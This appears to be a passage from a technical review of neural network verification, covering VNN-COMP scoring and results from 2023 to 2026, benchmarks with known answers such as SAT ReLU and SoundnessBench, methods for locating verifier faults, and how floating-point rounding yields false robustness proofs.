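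The same benchmark produced another perfect result in 2026. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 instances verified, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Again nobody found a counterexample, and ACT received 100 points. This could be a real advance or a repeat of 2023, and the organisers' scoring does not distinguish between the two. ACT compares sample runs of the network with its own computed bounds, which should expose some bugs. There was no sign of such a check in Marabou's 2023 result. But ACT's other results are a reason for caution. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, ACT proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. On another benchmark, with distorted handwritten digits, ACT lost points on seven of the eight instances that had a violation.

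### When a counterexample counts

The rules also depend on anyone being able to check a counterexample by running the network. In 2025 the organisers found that some inputs violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another, because rounding can make the network's output differ slightly between hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that they had not seen this in earlier years. They published two sets of results. For the first, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property on the organisers' machine. For the second, they also accepted inputs that missed a violation by at most 0.000001.

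| Tool | Score, zero tolerance | Score, small tolerance | Wrong or unsupported answers, zero tolerance | Wrong or unsupported answers, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
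| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

A more lenient rule for counterexamples produces more wrong answers because every counterexample that the organisers accept counts against the tools that answered "verified". SobolBox's accepted "verified" answers fell by 382, from 1,122 to 740, and its errors rose by the same number. For each of the other four tools whose errors rose, the increase also equals the drop in accepted "verified" answers.

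Wu (2025) noted in an email to participants, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, that the choice of rule only swapped fifth and sixth place. The choice mattered much more for judging soundness, since NNV had no errors under one rule and 19 under the other.

Both rules can penalise a tool for a correct result. Suppose the lowest value of h on the permitted inputs is 0.0000005, so the property h > 0 holds. With the small tolerance, the input that gives this value would still pass as a counterexample, and a verifier that proved the property would lose 150 points. With zero tolerance, a tool that finds a real violation can lose 150 points because the organisers' machine rounds differently.

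In 2026 the organisers separated the two effects of a counterexample, earning points for its finder and taking points from others. They check the input against the permitted set with no tolerance, then run the network in a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime:

| Submitted input | Output in the organisers' run | Points for the finder | Tools that answered "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Violates the property | +10 | −150 |
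| Permitted | Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | +10 | No effect |
| Permitted | Misses by more | −150 | No effect |
| Not permitted | Any | −150 | No effect |

A near miss can therefore no longer overturn a correct proof. The drawback is that two tools can now each earn 10 points for opposite answers to the same instance, although one of them must be wrong. The margin for a near miss is also 100 times as wide as the 2025 tolerance.

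Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule leaves a deeper problem unsolved. The organisers run the network with rounded numbers, while many verifiers treat its arithmetic as exact. A counterexample very close to the boundary can pass or fail depending on details of the software. Fixing the software version makes the verdict repeatable but not necessarily correct. The hardware can also vary, because the check runs on the processor of whichever machine type the tool's team chose.

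### The 2026 results

The table gives the regular-track scores, out of a possible 2,400, and the results on two benchmarks whose makers know at least some of the answers. SAT ReLU consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas with known answers, rewritten as networks. SoundnessBench had 60 instances. A dash means the tool solved nothing there or did not take part.

| Tool | Score | Penalised answers, all benchmarks | SAT ReLU: correct | SoundnessBench: correct |
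|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1 | 100 | 59 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 0 | 100 | 53 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 0 | 89 | 21 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 94 | 100 | 27 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 0 | 50 | – |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1 | 99 | 14 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 0 | 100 | – |
| n2v | 984.5 | 0 | 50 | 14 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 14 | 65 | 11 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 10 | 51 | – |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 58 | 31 | – |
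| SobolBox | 450.8 | 2 | 49 | – |
| Agate | 0 | 955 | 1 | – |

A penalised answer can be either a false proof or a correct report of a violation with a missing or invalid counterexample. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,866 and overtaken PyRAT if it had answered "unknown" on the 94 instances where it was penalised, 86 of which were in a benchmark of sentence classifiers. α,β-CROWN's single penalty came on a SoundnessBench instance that no other tool answered, so it was presumably for a counterexample that failed the check. Without the penalty, the tool would have come first on SoundnessBench. α,β-CROWN lost all of its 56 missing points on benchmarks that its own team had proposed, mostly because of ACT's result on the vision transformers.

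A high score on the known-answer benchmarks can reflect success at finding counterexamples rather than sound proofs. NNV and n2v scored 50 on SAT ReLU by finding every violation, without proving anything. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck 39, while no other tool found more than 14. An instance with a planted counterexample tests a verifier's proofs only if the verifier fails to find the counterexample, so the benchmark mostly did not test the proofs of α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck. CORA found none of the counterexamples and attempted proofs but claimed no false ones, which is better evidence of soundness than a higher score would have been. NeuralSAT received penalties on eight instances for which α,β-CROWN had supplied valid counterexamples.

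The organisers did not use the known answers for scoring. If every tool had missed a planted counterexample, a false "verified" would have earned 10 points. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore using known answers as the ground truth. Kaulen and colleagues said the same the year before.

SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal entry that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote partly to show which benchmarks have become easy. It runs PGD, computes linear bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither settles the question, without ever splitting the problem. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 46%. On a malware classification benchmark it solved 149 of 150, one fewer than α,β-CROWN, so that benchmark hardly separates advanced verifiers from simple ones any more. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark it found as many violations as α,β-CROWN but proved no properties, because the proposers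 had already removed the images that basic linear bounds can handle.

Kaulen also proposed a benchmark meant to stay hard. He ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and sorted the properties by running time. Of the 60 he picked, 18 had timed out and another 18 had taken more than 100 seconds. This method defines difficulty by one tool's performance, much as the SAT Competition does with MiniSat, and it puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it had already failed to solve nearly a third of the instances. α,β-CROWN still came first in the competition, solving 38 instances. Vibecheck solved 33 and SuperSimple 11, all of them violations.

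Vibecheck came second in both tracks, and an AI model wrote it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines several known methods, including linear bounds like those in α,β-CROWN, with a branch-and-bound solver that its developers think may be new. An older verifier from the same university, nnenum, came eleventh with 58 penalised answers, while Vibecheck had none.

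No other tool produced a valid counterexample to any of Vibecheck's 1,947 proofs. Vibecheck also got all 50 unsatisfiable SAT ReLU instances right, and the correct answers to those don't depend on what other tools find. But the SAT ReLU networks have a single hidden layer, so this is little evidence that its proofs for large image classifiers are correct. The only check on those proofs is whether another entrant finds a counterexample. In the longer term, the organisers want to require a proof with every "verified" result, as the SAT Competition does for "unsatisfiable" results.

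## Neural networks generated with known answers

Several researchers have built networks for which they know the correct answer before any verifier runs, to catch false proofs that searches for counterexamples miss. The answer can come from a logic formula, a counterexample planted during training, an older instance with the same answer, or a mathematical proof about the network's structure.

### Random formulas written as networks

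Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU benchmark from 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable, a range that includes 4.27, the ratio near which random 3-SAT is hardest. An ordinary SAT solver can solve formulas of this size, so anyone can confirm the answers without a neural network verifier.

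Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Verifiers work with ranges of real numbers, so they also consider values such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that handles this with two outputs. The first, y₁, is at least 1 when an assignment makes the formula true. The second, y₂, is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample must have y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, so one exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

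The four clauses over two variables that exclude every assignment show why both outputs are needed. For "x or y", a neuron can compute ReLU(1 − x − y), which is 1 if both variables are false and 0 if at least one is true. "Not y" counts as 1 − y, which gives the other three neurons:

| | Formula | x = 0, y = 0 | x = 1, y = 0 | x = 0.5, y = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | ReLU(1 − x − y) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
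| x or not y | ReLU(y − x) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not x or y | ReLU(x − y) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| not x or not y | ReLU(x + y − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₁ | 1 minus the sum of the four | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y₂ | see below | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The input (0.5, 0.5) satisfies the clause part, although the formula has no solution. Only y₂ rules it out. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the condition that forces binary values as

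x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0

The left side equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x above it, so it is 0 only at 0 and 1. Adding it up over both variables gives y₂, which is therefore 0 only at the four true-or-false assignments. The four clause neurons add up to |x − y| + |1 − x − y|, so y₁ reaches 1 only at (0.5, 0.5). At that point y₂ is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no input passes both tests.

This agrees with the benchmark's description, which specifies one hidden layer with c + 2v neurons for c clauses and v variables. With four clauses and two variables, the network here has eight. Each variable has one neuron that computes ReLU(2x − 1) and one that passes x on unchanged. The description doesn't specify the clause neurons, so the table uses a simple choice that fits.

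A verifier that uses linear bounds cannot settle this example immediately. On the range from 0 to 1, the line that bounds ReLU(2x − 1) from above is x itself, so the relaxed y₂ can be 0 for any input, and (0.5, 0.5) still looks like a counterexample. The verifier has to split the range of x at 0.5, after which y₂ ≤ 0 forces x to be 0 in the lower half and 1 in the upper half. Each split therefore works like a SAT solver's guess about a variable.

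The benchmark contains both kinds of formula, so it can expose both false proofs and false reports of violations. Manino and colleagues also wrote 96 such networks as C programs to test software verifiers, and again half contain a violation. These programs belong to a collection that SV-COMP has included since 2026.

### Networks trained to hide a counterexample

A translated formula has a very unusual network structure. SoundnessBench uses ordinary kinds of network instead, and Zhou and colleagues plant the counterexamples by training. They start with 20 random inputs per network, each with a random label, 0 or 1. For ten of these they also choose a planted input, in which every number differs from the original by 98% to 100% of the permitted ε. The network has to give the planted input the wrong label and still label the rest of the permitted set correctly, as far as attacks can tell. The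 training loss, which the training tries to make as small as possible, has one part for each aim:

L = L_plant + L_hide

L_plant = average of max(0, s_right − s_wrong + 0.01)

Here s_right and s_wrong are the scores of the correct label and the planted wrong label. If they are 1.30 and 1.20, the loss is 0.11, and training raises s_wrong relative to s_right. Once s_wrong is 0.01 higher than s_right, the loss is 0 and no longer widens the gap. An ordinary training loss would keep widening it, which makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find. The printed formula takes s_right at the original input, but the stated aim requires both scores at the planted input.

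L_hide applies adversarial training to all 20 inputs. In each round, PGD searches the permitted set for an input that the network mislabels, and the network then trains on that input. Correcting one mislabeled input often undid the correction of an earlier one, so Zhou and colleagues trained on the inputs found in the last 300 rounds together.

Both refinements were necessary. Across four settings, training with the 0.01 cap produced an average of 5.8 to 10 hidden counterexamples out of 10, compared with at most 1.2 without it. When the network trained only on the latest attack points, no counterexample stayed hidden.

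After training, the researchers attacked each network much harder, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second package of attacks. They dropped every planted instance on which an attack succeeded, which left 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples across 26 networks. The ten other inputs per network stay in the benchmark so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

Zhou and colleagues then ran four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. Every "verified" result in this table is false. Where a cell gives a range, the rate depended on whether the tool split the inputs or the neurons.

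| Networks | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 | Marabou 2024 | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5, 25 inputs | 9 | 67–100% | 33–100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tanh, 75 inputs | 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0% | 0% | 90% | – | – |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | – |
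| All others | 166 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs on 19 of the 20 planted transformer instances. Marabou's developers suspect its use of Gurobi here too, but nobody has found the exact cause.

Some of the zero counts for false claims are weak evidence of soundness. PyRAT and Marabou 2024 made no false claims on the average-pooling and tanh networks, but they also proved nothing there, even for the inputs without planted counterexamples. Their zero counts on the plain convolutional networks are better evidence because both tools proved some properties there.

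The α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT errors both came from auto_LiRPA, the software package that the two tools used to compute their bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average at each position. A window of three numbers that moves one step at a time turns the row 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 into 1, 2, 3. If it moves three steps at a time, it outputs only the first average, 1. The package calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so it returned wrong bounds, without any warning, when the window moved by a different amount.

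With neuron splitting, both verifiers wrongly reported all ten affected instances as verified, so comparing the answers of these two leading tools would not have revealed the error. The package's developers fixed the fault with the help of Zhou and colleagues' test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix. SuperSimple, the minimal entry in the 2026 competition, also builds on auto_LiRPA, so the competition still has entrants that could share an error.

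Researchers deliberately damaged α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to test how large a fault must be before SoundnessBench reveals it. In one experiment, the tools discarded a random share of the new subproblems after every round of splitting. On four convolutional networks, the first false "verified" result appeared only when that share reached 38% to 45%, so a verifier that discarded a third of its new subproblems each round would have passed. This is probably because each split turns one subproblem into two, so unless nearly half are discarded, the list keeps growing and the tool runs out of time before it can give a wrong answer.

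The competition's 2026 version of SoundnessBench contains two larger networks made of fully connected, convolutional and ReLU layers. Nearly every verifier supports these layers, so more tools can take part. But the networks contain no average pooling, tanh or attention, where the original benchmark exposed faults in verifiers.

### Splitting stable neurons

A tester can also take an instance that verifiers already solve and make it harder without changing its answer. ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, does this by turning stable neurons, which are always on or always off for the permitted inputs, into unstable ones.

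Suppose that a neuron computes ReLU(z) and that z lies between 2 and 4 for all permitted inputs. The neuron is always on and simply outputs z. A simple split inserts two new neurons in front of it:

p = ReLU(z − 3),  q = ReLU(3 − z)

The original neuron now computes ReLU(3 + p − q). If z = 2.5, then p = 0 and q = 0.5, so the neuron outputs 2.5. If z = 4, then p = 1 and q = 0, so it outputs 4. Since p − q always equals z − 3, the new network computes the same function as the old one, even for inputs outside the permitted set.

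The two networks are very different for a verifier. Both new neurons are unstable because z − 3 runs from −1 to 1. The best straight-line bounds on p and q together show only that 3 + p − q lies within 0.5 of z, whereas the verifier could previously establish that the output was exactly z. To recover that precision, it must split at z = 3, and make a similar split for every other neuron treated this way.

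The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark has 120 instances based on 20 properties from older benchmarks, including one on aircraft collision avoidance. The time limit for the altered networks is three times the limit for the originals.

The method doesn't create ground truth, so if nobody knows whether the property holds for the original network, nobody knows for the altered one either. But in exact arithmetic the two answers must match, so a verifier that proves the property for one network and finds a valid counterexample for the other has made an error. The answers may not match in rounded arithmetic, because computing 3 + p − q may round differently from computing z. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that the method also adds only one kind of difficulty.

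### Networks that are robust by construction

Troxell and colleagues wanted networks whose robustness they could prove on paper and whose difficulty they could increase step by step. Their generator, VeriStress-GT (GT stands for "ground truth"), has nine ways to build such a network. One uses pairs of neurons that can never both be off.

For an input x near x₀, the two neurons in a pair compute

ReLU(w·x + γ − w·x₀) and ReLU(−w·x + γ + w·x₀)

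and the correct label's score is the larger of the two outputs. Every other label scores 0. Take w = 1, x₀ = 0, γ = 0.1 and ε = 1, so that x lies between −1 and 1. The neurons then compute ReLU(x + 0.1) and ReLU(−x + 0.1).

Interval bounds treat the two neurons separately. The input to each ReLU lies between −0.9 and 1.1, so each output lies between 0 and 1.1. These bounds allow both outputs to be 0 at once, so the lower bound on the score is 0. That is not enough, because the correct label has to score higher than the others.

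x + 0.1 and −x + 0.1 always add up to 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more. The score is 0.1 + |x|, so it never falls below 0.1. The same argument works for any w, x₀ and ε, with γ in place of 0.1.

With a single pair, a verifier can tighten the bound without splitting. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so the two outputs add up to at least 0.2 and the larger one is at least 0.1. To make this harder, Troxell and colleagues used up to 128 pairs in a network with 100 inputs, took the lowest result among the pairs as the label's score, and reduced γ to as little as 0.00001.

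A related construction for image networks uses two copies of a neuron that differ only in their constant, for example ReLU(s + 0.1) and ReLU(s − 0.1). The first output is never smaller than the second. But if s can be anything from −1 to 1, interval bounds put the first output between 0 and 1.1 and the second between 0 and 0.9. These ranges give a lower bound of −0.9 for the first output minus the second.

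The researchers generated 225 instances and ran five verifiers on them, with a limit of ten minutes each. The table shows how many instances each tool correctly proved robust.

| Type of network | Why the label cannot change | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired neurons | One of each pair is always on | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
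| Exact radius | ε is just below the computed distance to the nearest label change | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Corners | The worst input is a corner of the permitted set, and all corners pass | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Constant | The first layers map every permitted input to the same point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Contracting | Each layer shrinks the differences between inputs | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
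| Paired constants | The copy with the larger constant is never smaller | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Attention, dominant token | One token keeps most of the weight | 18 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention, fixed order | The top-scoring token never changes | 17 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Polynomial | A search finds no label change | 22 | 16 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 225 | 193 | 122 | 188 | 160 | 105 |

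A zero usually means the tool could not process that type of network, though PyRAT ran out of time on the polynomial ones. The nnenum column adds up to 105, but the paper's overall count for the tool is 102.

No tool was best on every type of network. PyRAT proved all 14 paired-neuron instances and NeuralSAT only six, but NeuralSAT did much better than PyRAT on the exact-radius networks. The tools all got the same results on the contracting networks, which made up nearly a quarter of the set. All the tests ran on ordinary processors, which probably put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage, since it is designed for graphics processors.

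Marabou reported five violations in networks labelled robust, NeuralSAT reported two and nnenum reported one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. For example, several tools failed when ε was 99.9% of the exact radius.

All 225 instances are labelled robust, so a program that always printed "verified" would get every one right. To look for false proofs, the researchers made ε slightly larger than the exact radius, which guarantees a violation. This exposed a fault in a popular verifier, which the paper does not name because of anonymous review.

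The fault lay in how the verifier handled "or". A picture of a 7 has a counterexample if some permitted change makes "1", or "2", or any other digit score at least as high as "7". In one optional preliminary step, the verifier checked these alternatives in turn but returned only the result of the last. If "1" could score that high but "9", the last digit on the list, could not, the verifier reported the picture as robust. The developers accepted a fix that returns "robust" only after ruling out every alternative.

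Some of the labels are more certain than others. A polynomial network is robust if the boundary between its two output labels does not enter the permitted set. Troxell and colleagues tested this by searching from 50 random starting points, but such a search can miss a place where the boundary enters. The exact-radius labels depend on an optimisation program that works with rounded numbers. The rounding matters little at half the exact radius but could matter at 99.99% of it. The paired-neuron labels depend only on the short argument about the sum.

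### Five measures of difficulty

A timeout shows that an instance was too hard for a tool but not why. Troxell and colleagues therefore describe each instance by five numbers, called its difficulty profile, that can be computed without running a verifier. The last column gives these values for the single pair of neurons above.

| Measure | Meaning | Single pair |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin | The correct label's smallest lead in a sample of permitted inputs | 0.1 |
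| Relative gap | How far the interval bound falls below that lead, divided by the lead | (0.1 − 0)/0.1 = 1 |
| Unstable share | The share of neurons that interval bounds cannot fix as on or off | 1 (both neurons of the pair) |
| Local variety | The logarithm of the number of different slopes found in the sample | log 2 ≈ 0.7 |
| Effective dimension | Roughly how many inputs the lead depends on | 1 |

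The effective dimension comes from the slopes g₁, …, g_d of the lead with respect to each input:

(|g₁| + … + |g_d|)² / (g₁² + … + g_d²)

This gives 1 if only one slope is nonzero, and 4 if four slopes are equal and the rest are zero. The profile uses the average over the sampled inputs.

The profile distinguishes cases that a timeout count would not. The corner networks have almost no local variety and an effective dimension near 0, yet verifiers slow down or time out on them as the relative gap grows. Developers could use these networks to work on tighter bounds. The paired-neuron networks also test how a tool chooses its splits. In an older benchmark of handwritten digits, the last 16 instances had relative gaps of at least 200,000, far larger than the others. In another, seven instances could each be proved by at most two of the five tools, and all seven had an effective dimension above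 1,000.

Relying on a single measure can be misleading. For example, the share of unstable neurons made little difference to how often tools timed out when the effective dimension was small. The researchers also tried many other measures and mostly dropped those that were poorly correlated with run times or timeouts. This selection may account for some of the profile's success at explaining timeouts in the same study.

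### Finding the fault inside a verifier

When a verifier gives a false proof, its developers have to find the cause, which is difficult in a network with thousands of neurons. DelBugV, a tool by Raya Elsaleh and Guy Katz (2023), applies delta debugging to this problem. According to Zhou and colleagues, it shrinks the failing network to the smallest structure that still triggers the unsound answer.

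As with formulas, simplifying the instance can change the correct answer. A developer can check for this by running the smaller network on the planted counterexample after each simplification. If the network still gives the wrong label and the verifier still returns "verified", the fault is still present. If the planted input no longer violates the property, "verified" may have become correct, and the developer has to undo the simplification. This method requires a known failure, so it cannot show that a verifier has a fault in the first place.

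Another check, built into ACT, needs neither a known answer nor a finished proof. Most verifiers prove a property by computing a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. A tester can run the network on a permitted input and compare each neuron's value with its bounds. One value outside its bounds proves that the bounds are wrong, and the first layer where this happens shows roughly where to look for the error. The check works on any network, even if the verifier later runs out of time.

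However, random inputs seldom produce values near the extremes. Suppose a neuron adds up 75 inputs, each between −0.2 and 0.2. The sum can reach 15, but for random inputs its standard deviation is only 1. If a faulty verifier gave 7.5 as the upper bound, random testing would almost certainly miss the error. A tester who set every input to 0.2 would find it at once, so the sample should include inputs chosen to bring neurons to their extreme values. After a split, the bounds apply only to part of the permitted set, and the test inputs must come from that part.

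Some verifier faults leave the bounds correct, and exposing them requires an instance with a known answer. Troxell and colleagues found a fault in which the verifier combined its results wrongly at the end. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with discarded subproblems, the bounds for the remaining subproblems could all be correct.

### Small networks and public answers

Most of these networks are small and have no practical use. The original SoundnessBench networks take 10, 25 or 75 numbers as input, compared with 3,072 for a small colour picture, and their labels are random. Zhou and colleagues chose small networks because verifiers tend to time out or fail to run on larger ones, which reveals no false proofs. The researchers compare their approach to fuzzing. All of these tests can miss a fault that appears only at full scale, for example when a tool runs short of memory.

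The hidden counterexamples lie very close to correctly labelled inputs in the two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured the distance. On average, changing each number in the input by at most 0.00026 was enough to restore the correct label in one network, where ε was 0.5, and 0.00073 was enough in the other, where ε was 0.2. This closeness makes the counterexamples hard to find and the test strict. The wrong label is meant to lead by only about 0.01, so bounds that are too optimistic by slightly more than that can produce a false proof. But with so small a lead, rounding could also change which label wins. The results also provide little evidence about wider regions of wrong answers that attacks miss for other reasons.

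Developers can also learn the answers to a public benchmark, or at least how its networks were built. A program could recognise a SAT ReLU network by its shape, read the formula off the weights and pass it to a SAT solver. It would get all 100 answers right without being able to verify any other network. For SoundnessBench, developers can learn from the published method that every planted input lies close to a corner of the permitted set. With ten input dimensions, the regions near the corners make up only about one part in 10¹⁷ of the set, so knowing this greatly narrows the search.

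The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed VNN-COMP's version of SoundnessBench and also competes on it. Kaulen and colleagues explain that entrants must fix their settings before the organisers publish the final test sets. Entrants can still prepare for tests built by a known method.

Some evidence suggests that making a benchmark public can change results on it substantially. After Manino and colleagues released the first version of their C programs, most software verifiers did much better on them between 2023 and 2024. The improvement may reflect repaired faults, tuning to the benchmark, or both.

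With a generator, organisers can get around this by producing new instances and keeping the answers secret until the tools have run. New random formulas and paired-neuron networks take almost no effort to make. SoundnessBench networks have to be trained, but when Zhou and colleagues retrained two of them four more times with different random seeds, each new network still had at least four hidden counterexamples, and most had eight or more. Changing the seed would not hide how the counterexamples are planted, so organisers would also have to move them away from the corners. Zhou and colleagues recommend retraining the networks whenever a verifier adopts an attack strong enough to find the counterexamples.

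## Rounding errors in neural network verification

Even a verifier without the bugs that planted counterexamples expose can certify a network that misbehaves. Most verifiers prove properties of a network as if it computed with real numbers, which have unlimited precision. But the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds the result of almost every operation.

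### Why the order of a sum matters

The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits. Near 100,000,000 it can represent only every eighth whole number, so 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. The order of the operations then changes the result:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The order in which floating-point numbers are added can change the result because of rounding, which doesn't happen with real numbers. A neuron may add up thousands of products, and the software picks the order mainly for speed. The rounding effects differ between machines. *TAO* (2025) lists the order of additions, the merging of several operations into one and the scheduling of work as reasons why the same network can give different outputs. Systems that remove this variation run more slowly.

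Rounding can also break a property that holds for real numbers. In real arithmetic, SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but Manino and colleagues give a case where it does in 32-bit arithmetic. The result is 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.00000286.

### False proofs from verifiers that ignored rounding

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes its problems to the optimisation program Gurobi. They used 32 images of handwritten digits and 32 from CIFAR-10, and ran each network with five implementations of its convolutional layers, giving 320 cases. In 82 cases, they found a permitted image that the running network labelled differently, although MIPVerify had reported that none existed. The fastest type of convolution, which also has the largest rounding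 errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard had adjusted the images to lie almost exactly at the limit of what the network classifies robustly, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary images. CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on linear bounds, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the adjusted ones. Its bounds were too loose to certify such close cases, so it gave no false proofs for them. It did give false proofs for networks that the researchers had built to cause them.

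*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes a related 2021 result by Zombori and colleagues. A complete verifier certified networks as robust even though their makers had built in hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger.

More recent verifiers may have similar trouble. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) ran five tools on nine SAT ReLU instances, with the quick searches for counterexamples switched off. On a CPU, α,β-CROWN returned "verified" for two networks that had a violation, and it repeated one of these errors on a GPU. PyRAT made the same two errors on a GPU. On a CPU, where it rounds its bounds safely, PyRAT made no errors but finished only one instance in five minutes.

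Tsao and Talbot blame rounding but did not trace the individual errors. The explanation is plausible because a counterexample in SAT ReLU must have y₂ ≤ 0, and a correct solution of the formula gives a y₂ of exactly 0. If rounding raises a lower bound on y₂ to 0.00000001, the verifier discards the solution. A mistake in how the tools treat exact equality could have the same effect. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made no errors on this benchmark with their usual settings.

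### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact output of the network, even though the verifier computes with rounded numbers. It is practically sound if its bounds hold for every output that the deployed network can produce, including outputs that vary from run to run. They prove that interval methods, the usual way to achieve theoretical soundness, do not guarantee practical soundness.

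To stay sound for exact arithmetic, an interval method rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up after each operation. For the sum above, this gives:

| Order of operations | Exact result | 32-bit result | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 8 |
| (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

Both intervals contain the exact result, so both are theoretically sound. But if the verifier uses the second order and the network uses the first, the verifier's interval is [1, 1] and the network outputs 0. Szász's slides (2025) show the same effect in 64-bit arithmetic. A verifier that follows the network's order and precision avoids the problem, because rounding to the nearest number never gives less than rounding down or more than rounding up.

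The order of the additions may be unknown, however, or may change between runs. Ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness therefore takes much more computation. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the problem is NP-hard, which would make a fast general method unlikely.

The expense lies in finding tight bounds. A standard estimate from numerical analysis covers every order at once and takes almost no time. It limits the error in a sum of n numbers to about

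(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in the 32-bit format. For the three numbers above, this allows an error of about 24, so the result could lie anywhere from −23 to 25. That is correct for any order but much looser than either interval in the table.

Szász and colleagues also tested several well-known verifiers on networks that behaved differently in different computing environments, and every verifier was vulnerable. The results refute the verifiers' practical soundness but do not show how often ordinary networks have this problem, because the researchers designed the test networks to mislead verifiers.

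### Certification that allows for rounding

Murray adds an allowance for rounding to a quick test of robustness. The test uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the lead of the winning label can change per unit of change in the input. If the lead at the original input is m, and permitted inputs lie within Euclidean distance ε of it, the label cannot change in exact arithmetic as long as

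m > L · ε

Murray's version requires

m > L · ε + E

where E is an upper limit on what rounding can do to the comparison, at the original input and at every other permitted input. For example, if m = 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the input passes the first test because 2 > 1.5. It passes the second only if E is below 0.5.

The table shows the share of test cases that each version certified for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran the networks in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measurements to reduce E.

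| Test set | ε | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding allowed for | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour pictures) | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 0.3 | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
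| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 0.3 | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

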